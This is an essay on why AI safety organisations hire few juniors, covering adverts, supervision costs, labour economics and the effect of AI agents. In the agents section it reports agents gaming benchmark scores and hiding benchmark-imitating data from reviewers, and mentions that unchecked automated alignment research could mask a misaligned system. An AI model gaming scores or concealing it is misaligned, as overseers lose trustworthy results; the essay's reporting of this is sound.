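An advert that sets no minimum experience may still not be aimed at beginners, as the salaries show. METR offers $250,000 to $450,000 a year for the research post, about the same as the $286,000 to $429,000 for the infrastructure post, which requires eight years' experience. Anthropic's range starts at $350,000. For Model Transparency, the institute has a pay scale with five levels, from £65,000 to £145,000. It says it is open to people with varied experience, but it expects to hire at the second level, which starts at £85,000, or perhaps at the third for exceptional candidates.

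Welcoming language is also easy for an employer to use. METR encourages people to apply even if their background doesn't seem a perfect fit, because it would rather read more applications than miss someone promising. This is sensible for METR, but junior applicants can learn almost nothing from it about their chances.

Job sites also introduce errors, so a survey of adverts collected from them would partly measure the sites' guesses about experience. One site's copy of the AI Security Institute's Model Transparency advert lists "3+ years" as the experience required, but the original doesn't include that figure. Another site labels the Alignment Red Team job "Junior", although the institute was hiring for that team at every level up to principal.

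Non-technical jobs can be far more open to people early in their careers. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research organisation, suggests in its *Hiring Associate* advert that the post might suit people one to three years into a first job in operations or administration. None of the eight technical adverts is aimed as clearly at people at that stage.

### Who gets hired

Hiring records should show how much experience employers want, but no technical employer seems to publish how many years its new staff had worked. The closest substitute is data on what people do after a fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reports that, according to MATS, 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in the field. Since the programme takes some undergraduates, at least a few people probably entered the field while still junior. The figure doesn't show how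 many, because some fellows were already experienced and others may have spent years elsewhere before finding a job in the field.

The 80% figure is also a poor forecast for people finishing now. Zurek expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. If 80% of 2,000 found work in the field, that would be 1,600 people, more than twice the technical workforce in the September 2025 tally. The gap is smaller in practice because some people complete two fellowships and some continue as PhD students or on grants. It still seems unlikely that employers could hire most of the fellows, and with that much choice they can pick those who already have experience.

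Grantmaking is not technical research, but it shows how much actual hiring can differ from stated requirements. 80,000 Hours has described grantmaking as a job people reach after becoming experts in a field, but Zurek found that foundations often hire quite junior people for it. Julian Hazell, for example, took a first full-time AI safety job at Coefficient Giving straight after graduate school. One grantmaker told Zurek that traits such as agency and commitment to the mission don't depend on experience, so it is usually better to hire someone young and give them time to learn. This grantmaker also started young, which may have influenced that view. It is not known whether technical research teams also settle for junior people when they can't find experienced ones, and advertised minimum requirements can't be used to find out.

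### Years or independence

Most of these sources make more sense if employers treat years of experience as a stand-in for independence, meaning the ability to choose, scope and finish work with little guidance. In its Alignment Red Team advert, the institute separates the two. It asks for only one year of professional Python, but also for the ability to work autonomously on complex research and at least one completed AI safety project that involved substantial engineering and experiments on frontier models. A former research fellow with fourteen months in a first job might therefore meet the essential requirements, while a programmer with ten years at a bank and no such project doesn't.

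A long career is neither strictly necessary nor enough for research posts. Model Transparency applicants must be as happy defining their own agenda as working towards shared goals, and its research scientists need research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and avoid dead ends. METR wants researchers who can take a confusing question and produce something useful from it. The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot accepted projects in place of years of experience, and in interviews in late 2025, MATS Research heard a similar demand for people who need minimal supervision. Infrastructure engineering is the exception among the eight adverts. METR requires years of experience for those jobs, though it will accept equivalent expertise for the platform job.

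An employer who selects only for independence will still hire mostly experienced people, because most people learn to run a project by working on several, which takes time. The institute's one-year minimum already excludes a student who has never had a programming job, however good their research. But an employer who asks for finished, independent work can hire the few juniors who have done some, whereas a strict four-year rule would exclude every junior.

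Independence is also harder to check than years of experience. METR evaluates candidates for its research post mainly through work tests, and its *Careers* page describes an in-person work trial of about two days, usually paid. Apollo sets a take-home test of around two and a half hours, followed by three technical interviews based on tasks from the job. These methods give a junior without a famous employer a fair chance to show that they can code and run an experiment. But two days is too short to find out whether someone will choose a good question and still be making progress on it three months later. To judge that, an employer has to rely on finished projects, references from people who have worked with the candidate, or years of experience.

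## Why organisations say they cannot take on more juniors

An employer who can't tell from a short trial whether a junior will learn to work independently could hire them anyway and find out over several months. Many employers say they would like to do this, but their senior staff have no time to supervise another newcomer.

### What employers told MATS in late 2025

MATS gives the fullest version of this argument, based on John Teichman's interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies, and most of the interviews were about technical work. MATS calls the result "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", so readers cannot tell how many of the 23 held a particular view.

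According to the interviewees, a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the guidance drops. Many talented juniors are arriving, so organisations run out of supervisors long before they run out of applicants. Extra money doesn't solve this, because it pays a junior's salary but doesn't give senior researchers more time to supervise. Organisations therefore hire only people who need very little supervision, who are usually experienced. They also become afraid of hiring mistakes, since a weak hire takes up supervision time that a better one could have had, so they rely heavily on calibrated references, which come from someone who has worked with the candidate and whose standards the employer knows.

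MATS also heard about a few large, established organisations that clearly had the capacity to grow. Internal rules on headcount stopped them, so more supervisors would not create more posts there.

Outside juniors also miss out on frontier companies' implementation roles, which involve building safety research into products. According to MATS, the companies fill these roles largely from their own engineers, who already know the internal systems. Nobody can practise this work outside a frontier company, and it takes software skills that people usually develop over years in industry.

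The interviews record what employers believe about their own limits. MATS did not measure how long supervision took or check whether teams with more juniors did worse work. It is also easier for a hiring manager to say "we have no capacity" than "we didn't think the applicants were good enough".

Other sources agree with MATS, but few are independent of it. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek also concludes that senior people are scarce, but warns that many available sources are outdated or unreliable. Ryan Kidd of MATS commented on a draft of that review and gave Teichman's study its direction. For non-technical work, *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* suggests a similar pattern, with plenty of motivated juniors but few senior people in operations, management, communications and policy. A shortage of research supervisors can't explain that pattern, so some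 of the scarcity may exist because the field is young.

### Managers with 18 reports

In the January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and he believed that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. He said teams this flat consider whether a candidate is good enough "to warrant the extra management overhead" and could soon manage others. Hiring managers told Kidd that they had the money and a clear need, but that candidates did not meet their bar. The Future of Life Institute's *Can AI Do Our Alignment Homework?*, from February 2026, is a cross-post of the same conversation, so it isn't independent evidence.

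A manager with 18 reports who spent an entire 40-hour week on them could give each about two and a quarter hours. Even half-hour meetings with each would take nine hours. A junior who needs more time than that has to get it from colleagues, so the number of reports per manager is a poor measure of how much supervision a team can provide. A high number does suggest that these companies have chosen to work with little supervision from managers, which suits people who are already independent.

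METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also said that the supply of talent, not money, was holding METR back. She told Business Insider that it could raise enough to grow several times over, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. METR had 35 staff in August and was offering up to $503,000 a year. An organisation that can pay one experienced hire that much could afford several juniors, so the cost of salaries isn't stopping it from hiring them.

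### What one junior costs

Suppose a junior needs six hours of a senior researcher's time each week for planning experiments, reading code and talking through results. Three juniors would then take up 18 hours of the senior's 40-hour week, or 45%. All the numbers in this example are invented, because nobody seems to have published how much time supervision takes in AI safety.

Six hours is 15% of the senior's week. Each junior therefore adds to the team's output only by producing more than 15% of what a senior produces in a full week. If h is the hours of supervision and q is the junior's output as a share of a senior's, the weekly gain from one junior is:

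gain = q − h/40

At ten hours of supervision, the junior has to produce 25% of a senior's output to break even. At two hours, 5% is enough.

Both numbers change as the junior learns. The table covers one junior's first year in quarters of 13 weeks. The last column is a running total, in weeks of a senior's work.

| Quarter | Supervision per week | Cost to the senior | Junior's output | Weekly gain or loss | Running total |
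|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | 15% | 5% | −10% | −1.3 weeks |
| 2 | 4 hours | 10% | 10% | 0% | −1.3 weeks |
| 3 | 3 hours | 7.5% | 15% | +7.5% | −0.3 weeks |
| 4 | 2 hours | 5% | 25% | +20% | +2.3 weeks |

The team does not recover the time it spends on this junior until the fourth quarter. If the junior leaves after six months, the employer has lost 1.3 weeks of senior work, and after nine months it is still slightly behind. If they leave at the end of the year, the employer has gained a little but misses a second year, which would have added another 10.4 weeks at the fourth-quarter rate. The junior's next employer gets that gain instead, so the field as a whole may lose nothing.

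The sum treats all of a senior's hours as equally valuable, which they probably aren't. Six hours scattered across the week may break up the long stretches when a researcher does their best thinking, in which case the senior loses more than 15% of their output. The sum also compares hiring a junior with hiring nobody. An employer who could fill the same post with an experienced person would expect a junior to do more than break even.

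Economists have measured something close to this burden in ordinary software engineering. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) studied engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together and others were spread across buildings or cities, so only the first group lost proximity when the offices closed in 2020. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received more comments on their code, and the difference was largest for the newest and youngest.

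Advising juniors reduced the senior engineers' own output. On teams that sat together, senior engineers wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main codebase than those elsewhere, a large difference given that engineers at the firm typically wrote about two. The gap disappeared once everyone worked from home. Junior engineers who had previously sat with their teams then wrote more programs than before, which suggests that the earlier advice had a lasting effect.

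The study can't supply the missing number for AI safety. It measured the effect of sitting near colleagues, and supervision was only part of that. One of its measures of experience was more than sixteen months at the firm, which is far less experience than a research lead has. Reviewing someone's code is also easier than teaching them which experiment is worth running, so supervising a junior researcher could well take more time.

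### How fast the senior ranks can grow

If seniors are scarce because they take years to train, the field can only add them slowly. Suppose each senior trains k juniors at a time, training takes T years, and a share f of the juniors become seniors. If no senior leaves, the number of seniors is 1 + kf times as large after T years, and the yearly growth rate is:

growth = (1 + kf)^(1/T) − 1

If each senior trains one junior at a time, training takes three years and half the juniors succeed, the number of seniors grows about 14% a year and doubles in around five years. If each senior trains two juniors and training takes two years, with the same success rate, the number grows about 41% a year and doubles in two years. Starting from the first case, doubling only the number of juniors raises growth to about 26% a year, and shortening only the training raises it to about 22%. These inputs are also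 illustrative.

Departures matter a lot when growth is slow. If a tenth of seniors leave the field each year but their trainees still finish, growth in the first example drops from 14% to about 7%. Experienced people from other fields can make up the difference, and they need less of other people's time. This is a sensible reason for a field that wants to grow quickly to prefer them, although it doesn't help juniors.

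*AI safety undervalues founders*, a 2025 post that Kidd introduced as "a lot of hot takes", gives some real growth rates. Deployed research talent was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year, applications from would-be MATS mentors by 1.5, and fellowship applications even faster. The 1.25 figure falls between the two examples above, but it seems to cover researchers at every level, so it doesn't show how fast the field produces seniors. Even if fellowship applications had grown by a factor of only 1.5 a year, applications per deployed researcher would have risen by 20% a year and doubled in under four years.

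The mentor acceptance rate at MATS is hard to reconcile with the claim that supervisors are the scarce resource. MATS accepted everyone who applied to supervise fellows in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

Some of them may have lacked experience or worked on topics that MATS considered less important. But mentoring a fellow is also an easier commitment than employing a junior, because MATS finds the fellow, pays the stipend and provides a research manager, and the arrangement has an end date. If senior people will supervise a newcomer on those terms but won't hire one, lack of time can't be the only reason.

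Some teams have grown much faster than any of these rates. In the January interview, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR AI, a research nonprofit, was doubling. A team could triple its seniors in a year by training alone only if every senior trained two others to that level. That isn't plausible, so a team growing this fast must either recruit people trained elsewhere or let its share of less experienced staff rise. The teams can't all grow by recruiting from one another.

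### An earlier shortage at Open Philanthropy

An organisation that says "We cannot take on more juniors" could mean that another junior would make its work worse, even counting everything they would later contribute. It could also mean that the junior would be worth training, but that it would have to provide the training while others got most of the benefit, in which case "will not" would be more accurate than "cannot".

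Open Philanthropy described a similar problem after hiring research analysts in 2018 (Muehlhauser 2019, *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*). The analysts were generalists who would help to evaluate grants, so this is not evidence about technical research. In its plans for that year, Open Philanthropy had called recruiting, training and mentoring them "a long-term investment in our future". More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share the organisation's aims. Twelve people took part in a three-month paid trial, and Open Philanthropy hired four of them, plus one applicant who had done so well on the work tests that no trial was needed.

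Muehlhauser concluded that the talent pool was strong but the organisation's ability to "assess and deploy" it was weak. For most of the people on trial, it took about two months to judge whether they suited the job. Much of the work was new to the organisation, so it had no finished examples to show them, and it had too few guides and training materials. Muehlhauser thought several of the people it could not take on might have excelled there.

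Supervisors were busy, but the organisation also had not defined the work well enough to hand it to a newcomer, and it expected to spend the next few years fixing that. An organisation in this position really can't absorb more people this year. Whether it can in five years depends partly on whether anyone has written guides to the work by then.

### Why training may not pay the employer

Economists have a long-standing explanation for why employers train too few people. If a skill is useful to many employers, a worker who learns it can ask for more pay or leave, so the firm that taught it doesn't get its money back. Emanuel and colleagues saw this at the online retailer. While the offices were closed, 1.2% of the engineers from teams that had sat together left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from teams split between buildings. By the end of the closure,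 almost a quarter of the first group had left, compared with a sixth of the second.

The retailer also hired a smaller share of young engineers while everyone worked from home. Less than a third of its new engineers were under 29 then, compared with more than half before the offices closed and after they reopened. Fewer young people may have applied, but the pattern is what one would expect from a firm that hires experienced people when training becomes difficult.

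*Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) applied similar reasoning to the discovery of talent, which matters even for someone who needs no training. In the model, a worker's ability shows only on the job, and every employer in the industry can then see it. Workers can't pay for their own trial or bind themselves to stay afterwards.

Suppose trying out a novice costs $50,000 of senior time, and one novice in four turns out to be worth $100,000 a year more than an ordinary veteran. Each trial then yields an average of $25,000 a year in extra value and pays for itself in two years. But once rivals notice the good novices, they bid their salaries up by $100,000, which wipes out the extra value to the employer that paid for the trials. Employers therefore compete for known veterans, including mediocre ones, and leave better novices untried.

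Terviö and two colleagues later looked for this in four decades of performance records from one "superstar" labour market. They report in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (2022) that more than a fifth of experienced hires were worse than the average recent novice, and around 40% fell below the standard that would have produced the best workforce in the long run. Replacing them with novices would have raised average ability by only a tenth of a standard deviation, though. AI safety has no comparable performance records, which makes it harder for rival employers to spot a good junior. The calibrated references that employers rely on provide some of the same information.

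The best experiment on the subject is Pallais (2014), *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*. Pallais advertised data-entry jobs of about ten hours on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelancers. From the 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less, Pallais chose 952 at random to hire and left the other 2,815 as a comparison group. Everyone who did the work got a public rating from one to five. Half of the 952 would also get a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality if they scored at least four.

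Over the next two months, 12% of newcomers in the comparison group found work on oDesk. The group earned $10 on average, including those who found no work. Among newcomers whom Pallais had selected for a job with an ordinary rating, 30% found work and the average was $27. The same treatment made no significant difference to people who had already worked on the site.

The workers can't have learned much from a few hours of data entry, and the timing of the benefit supports this. Getting one of the jobs brought no advantage while other employers could see only that the worker had been hired, and the benefit appeared in the week after the ratings became public. The experiment cost Pallais an average of $16.64 per hire, and after six months a job had raised a worker's earnings by about $66. Pallais estimated that the whole marketplace gained more than the experiment cost, even though the data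 entry itself was useless.

Pallais's oDesk study is strong evidence that employers can leave good people untried, but much weaker evidence that AI safety organisations should hire more of them. The data-entry jobs needed no training, and Pallais spent about five minutes managing each worker. In research, supervision is the main burden of taking on a junior, and a ten-hour task would show little about whether someone can work independently. Fellowships already do for AI safety some of what Pallais did for oDesk, because donors pay for the trial and other employers learn from the mentor's reference how it went.

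Caicedo, Espinosa and Seibold (2022), in *Unwilling to Train?*, studied a Colombian rule that required firms to train apprentices, with quotas that depended on firm size. Firms in low-skill sectors sought apprentices, while those in high-skill sectors tended to avoid them, and many of the high-skill firms faced large training costs. Caicedo and colleagues still estimated substantial overall benefits from more apprenticeships, especially once the supply of trained workers grew. It could easily be true in AI safety too that training juniors is costly for organisations but benefits the field overall.

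### The fear of diluting quality

One reason employers and others in the field are cautious is that rapid growth could lower the quality of the research. In the 2025 post on founders, Kidd recalled an influential 2022 memo that had argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety on these grounds. Kidd admitted not really understanding the worry, since programmes and funders can keep their standards high however many people apply, and most smart people currently work on something else. Even if the average researcher became weaker, Kidd expected a larger field to achieve more.

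A commenter with long experience of selecting people for grants disagreed, arguing that standards don't stay high on their own. People who feel unfairly excluded turn against the selectors, and some of them try to distort the field's judgement to get in, which makes every signal of talent less reliable. The commenter thought this was already happening at MATS, where the typical participant had been getting worse and half could no longer explain why AI might be an existential risk.

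Kidd replied that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentor ratings, coding-test scores and job placements had consistently improved. The commenter was not persuaded, because the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the process. Another critic complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in alignment and replaced them with people working on easier ones.

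Much of this disagreement is about what counts as quality. Scores on a coding test can rise while participants' interest in the larger risks declines, so both sides could be right. Kidd had no charts ready to show, so outsiders cannot check.

The worry also applies more to funders and open programmes than to employers. An organisation that picks one junior from hundreds of applicants has little effect on the field's overall standard. It could lower the standard of its own work by giving its senior staff more juniors than they can supervise well, but this is part of the supervision problem already described.

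### Expensive mistakes

The employers MATS interviewed felt they could not risk a bad hire, and the earlier example shows why. If a junior stays at the first-quarter level, using six hours of a senior's time a week and producing 5% of a senior's output, the team loses 5.2 weeks of senior work over a year. If the junior improves, the team gains 2.3 weeks. To break even within a year, an employer would need about 70% of its juniors to improve.

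That percentage is much lower under other arrangements. If the employer ends unsuccessful appointments after three months, a success rate of about 36% is enough. If it keeps everyone for the full year and the successful hires stay for a second year, it needs about 29%. Employers who fear mistakes could therefore take more chances if they could recognise failure early or persuade good people to stay.

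Recognising failure early is hard. Open Philanthropy needed about two months to judge people working in its own office. Some employers MATS spoke to thought even a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who work well only under close supervision.

Organisations may also be worse at hiring than they need to be. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* argued that the people who recruit for AI safety organisations often lack expertise in recruitment and do it because somebody has to. Without a clear description of what good work looks like, the commenter said, they become nervous and favour candidates they already know. This is one person's opinion, but it matches what Muehlhauser found at Open Philanthropy, where some of the work tests gave the organisation little information. If the commenter is right, organisations say they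 cannot take on more juniors partly because they don't know how to choose them.

### Urgency

Training also takes time that the field may not have. In the January 2026 interview, Kidd used 2033 as a middle estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, with a 20% chance by 2028, and many forecasters have moved their dates forward since. A junior who starts now and needs three years of training will become a senior at the end of 2029. Someone who thinks the most important decisions will come before then has good reason to spend a senior's hours on research rather than on training juniors. Employers also told MATS that they expected AI agents to reduce the demand for junior technical work.

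A shortage of time is a stronger argument against training future research leads than against hiring juniors at all. In the example above, the junior was adding to the team's output by the third quarter, long before anyone would call them senior. Organisations short of time therefore have reason to prefer juniors who will be useful within months, and to give less weight to who might be brilliant in five years.

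Putting off training can also do more harm when the need for staff is urgent. Lawmakers and researchers in the United States increasingly want independent auditors to check frontier AI companies, and Massachusetts has considered giving these auditors early access to models. Irwin reported in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (November 2026) that too few people had the right skills to staff such a system, and that training them might take longer than many realise. If auditing firms start recruiting in earnest, they will compete for the same experienced people that METR already can't find.

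### Evidence that would separate "cannot" from "will not"

Records of supervision time would be the easiest evidence to collect. A few organisations could log for three months how many hours seniors spend helping each colleague and how that changes with the colleague's experience. If seniors at organisations that turn juniors away already spend 25 hours a week supervising, the organisations' explanation is probably true, whereas five hours a week would mean something else is stopping them from hiring juniors.

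Past hiring would also help test whether a shortage of supervisors is the real reason. A team that lacks only supervisors should take on juniors soon after it gains a senior. If a team uses each new senior to do more research and hires no juniors, it is choosing not to train. It would also help to know how long juniors stay with the employer that trained them. If most stay for several years, the employer keeps most of the benefit, and the economists' explanation is much weaker.

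A funder could go further and run an experiment. It might offer one randomly chosen group of organisations a funded junior and six hours a week from a capable outside supervisor. A second group would get a funded junior and compensation for lost senior staff time, but no supervisor. If the first group accepted and the second refused, the limit would be supervision. If both accepted, the main obstacle would be money. If both refused, employers may doubt that the juniors are good enough, or have headcount rules or security restrictions that a grant cannot remove.

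To find out whether the juniors whom employers reject could have done the work, someone would have to follow applicants who narrowly missed being hired and compare them, two or three years later, with those who narrowly got in. The comparison would have to include people who gave up on AI safety, because leaving them out would make the rejected group look better than it was. It would also have to allow for the help successful applicants received after being hired.

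## How AI agents change the case for hiring juniors

The calculation for a junior's first year compared hiring the junior with hiring nobody. A team can now give the work to AI agents instead. These are programs that carry out a task over many steps by writing code, running it and reacting to the results. Agents may make a junior less valuable by doing the same tasks more cheaply, but they may also help the junior produce more and ask a senior colleague fewer questions. Which effect is larger depends partly on what juniors do in their first year.

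### First-year tasks that agents can do

METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

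Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, and many of a new researcher's assignments are shorter than that, such as repeating an experiment on a second model or writing a script to score its answers. But if an agent succeeds half the time, someone has to identify which attempts failed.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which would still cover a lot of first-year work. The difference between tests and real jobs may matter more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that estimates of METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from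 Google's.

METR also tried tasks that need judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The table compares typical first-year tasks with what agents have done in METR's tests and in the safety experiments described below. The last column is less certain because few studies have tested agents on those parts of the work.

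| First-year task | What agents do | What still seems to need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Propose a method, write the code, train a small model and score it, many times a day | Deciding what to measure |
| Writing evaluation code | Usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks | Designing an evaluation worth running |
| Preparing data | Build training sets from templates and public sources | Checking that the data doesn't copy the test |
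| Reading papers | Search for earlier methods and summarise them | Deciding which open question matters |

### Agents against human researchers

The most direct evidence from safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and had teams of five agents try to reduce each one in a small open model.

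An agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed its own, wrote the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. Any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions was excluded. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

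For comparison, 28 human researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary for general readers, reports that agents closed 85% of the deception gap and humans 20%. The corresponding chart in the paper apparently compares the agents' best methods with the *average* human idea, which makes the difference look larger than comparing the best of each would.

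The human researchers were also not very senior. They had at least one year of experience in technical AI safety, and 2.5 years on average, so some may still count as junior. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The study is better evidence of how agents compare with promising early-career researchers than of how they compare with research leads.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no clear difference, which is worse news for juniors who hope to contribute ideas.

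Agents are also cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's model usage and $150 an hour for a human researcher. In an earlier experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that this work cost $22 per agent-hour, including training the models. A MATS fellow's stipend comes to about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week, excluding computing costs. An agent's hour and a fellow's hour are not interchangeable, but where both can do the job, a team has little financial reason to choose the fellow.

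Someone still has to supervise the agents. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts at tasks that had a clear score and an automatic monitor. Mostly, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but some built training data that imitated the benchmark and tried to hide this from the reviewer.

Real projects are messier. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened. A team could hire a junior to do this reading, but only one who can tell when a result is wrong.

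### Where agents are still weak

No program can score whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' opinions as the answer key. Experienced safety researchers rated proposals that an AI model had written, discussed their disagreements with a partner and rated the proposals again. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the raters were confident and the two scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the experts preferred in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

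With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The human figure of 77% applies to pairs selected because the experts felt sure, and before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that was too little for a considered opinion.

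Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the same 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models judging such pairs give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers the question.

Skill at other work did not seem to carry over to judging proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance in the same study, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

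Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored highest on TasteVal, another benchmark of research taste. TasteVal may measure experimental design more than taste, and Mowshowitz suspects that some answers leaked. Even so, Mowshowitz doubts that a lack of taste will hold back automated research for long.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on ordinary office tasks done by staff at the research group Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

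Together, the two August studies suggest that agents can carry out research well when a program can score the result, but are much weaker when a person has to decide whether a plan is good. This supports employers who want judgment. It gives less support for hiring juniors, because the human raters in *TASTE* were experienced, and beginners might do no better than the models. Giving the same 92 pairs to a group of new fellows would be an easy way to test this.

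Poor judgment is also dangerous in safety work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automating research that is hard to check could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. A team that accepts this argument needs more people who read agents' conclusions carefully enough to find subtle errors.

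### Who gets more from the tools

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 believed that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than juniors do. Seniors recognise badly designed code and tell the agent how to fix it, while juniors often accept the output and the team later has to rewrite it. In their view, agents increase the supervision a junior needs, because a junior can now produce poor code much faster than a senior can read it.

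Some teams at frontier companies told MATS that their working methods had "completely changed" in three years. Companies still want iterators, but now look for ones who can also set a direction. When a reader asked how well its 2024 predictions had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

The opposite argument is that beginners have the most to gain from agents. A junior can ask one why a training run crashed, or what an unfamiliar function does, without interrupting anyone. They can also attempt projects that used to require a stronger programmer.

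There is good experimental evidence that AI coding tools help less experienced developers more, though it concerns older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025) reports experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave a randomly chosen group access to an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Developers with access completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained more. But a developer could read each of those suggestions in seconds. An agent returns a whole feature at once, and spotting a bad design in it takes the kind of experience that employers say juniors lack.

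The earlier formula can show what the disagreement is about. Suppose agents multiply a senior's output by m and a junior's by n. An hour of the senior's time is now worth m times as much, so the junior's weekly contribution, measured in weeks of a senior working without agents, is:

gain = nq − mh/40

As before, q is the junior's output, now measured without agents, and h is the weekly hours of supervision. The junior is worth having when n/m is greater than h/(40q). In the earlier invented figures, a junior in the third quarter needs three hours of help a week and produces 15% of a senior's output, so the threshold is 0.5. That junior is worth having even if agents help them only a little more than half as much as they help the senior. In the first quarter, when the junior needs six hours of help and produces 5% of a senior's output, agents would have to help the junior more than three times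 as much as the senior.

Both arguments can therefore be right at different points in the same year. If seniors gain most from agents, hiring a junior reduces the team's output more in the first months, but agents also make a junior who has learned to check their output more valuable in absolute terms. The formula leaves out the possibility that the senior could give the junior's tasks straight to an agent, in which case only the work that agents can't do should count towards n. Nobody seems to have measured m, n or the change in h for a safety team.

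### Young workers in the wider economy

If AI makes employers less willing to hire beginners, the effect should appear outside AI safety too. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examines this using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do. After late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment among software developers of that age fell nearly 20% by July 2025. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew.

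Higher interest rates are the obvious rival explanation, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm at the same time, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally, but not of one that hits software harder than other work. A 2022 tax change was such a shock, because American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they incurred it. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and the number of advertised software jobs was already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

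In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) compared firms instead of occupations, using résumés and job adverts covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Junior employment fell mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, not because they dismissed more.

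Interest rates alone don't easily explain why only juniors were affected. But firms that advertise for AI specialists differ from other firms in many ways, and companies that want to save money often stop graduate recruitment first. The study makes it more plausible that AI had an effect, but it doesn't separate that effect from other causes.

In Denmark, by contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no change in pay or hours after linking surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Its data end in 2024, and those of the American studies end in 2025, when METR's time horizon was only an hour or two. None of the three studies can therefore show how agents that complete a day's work have affected hiring since.

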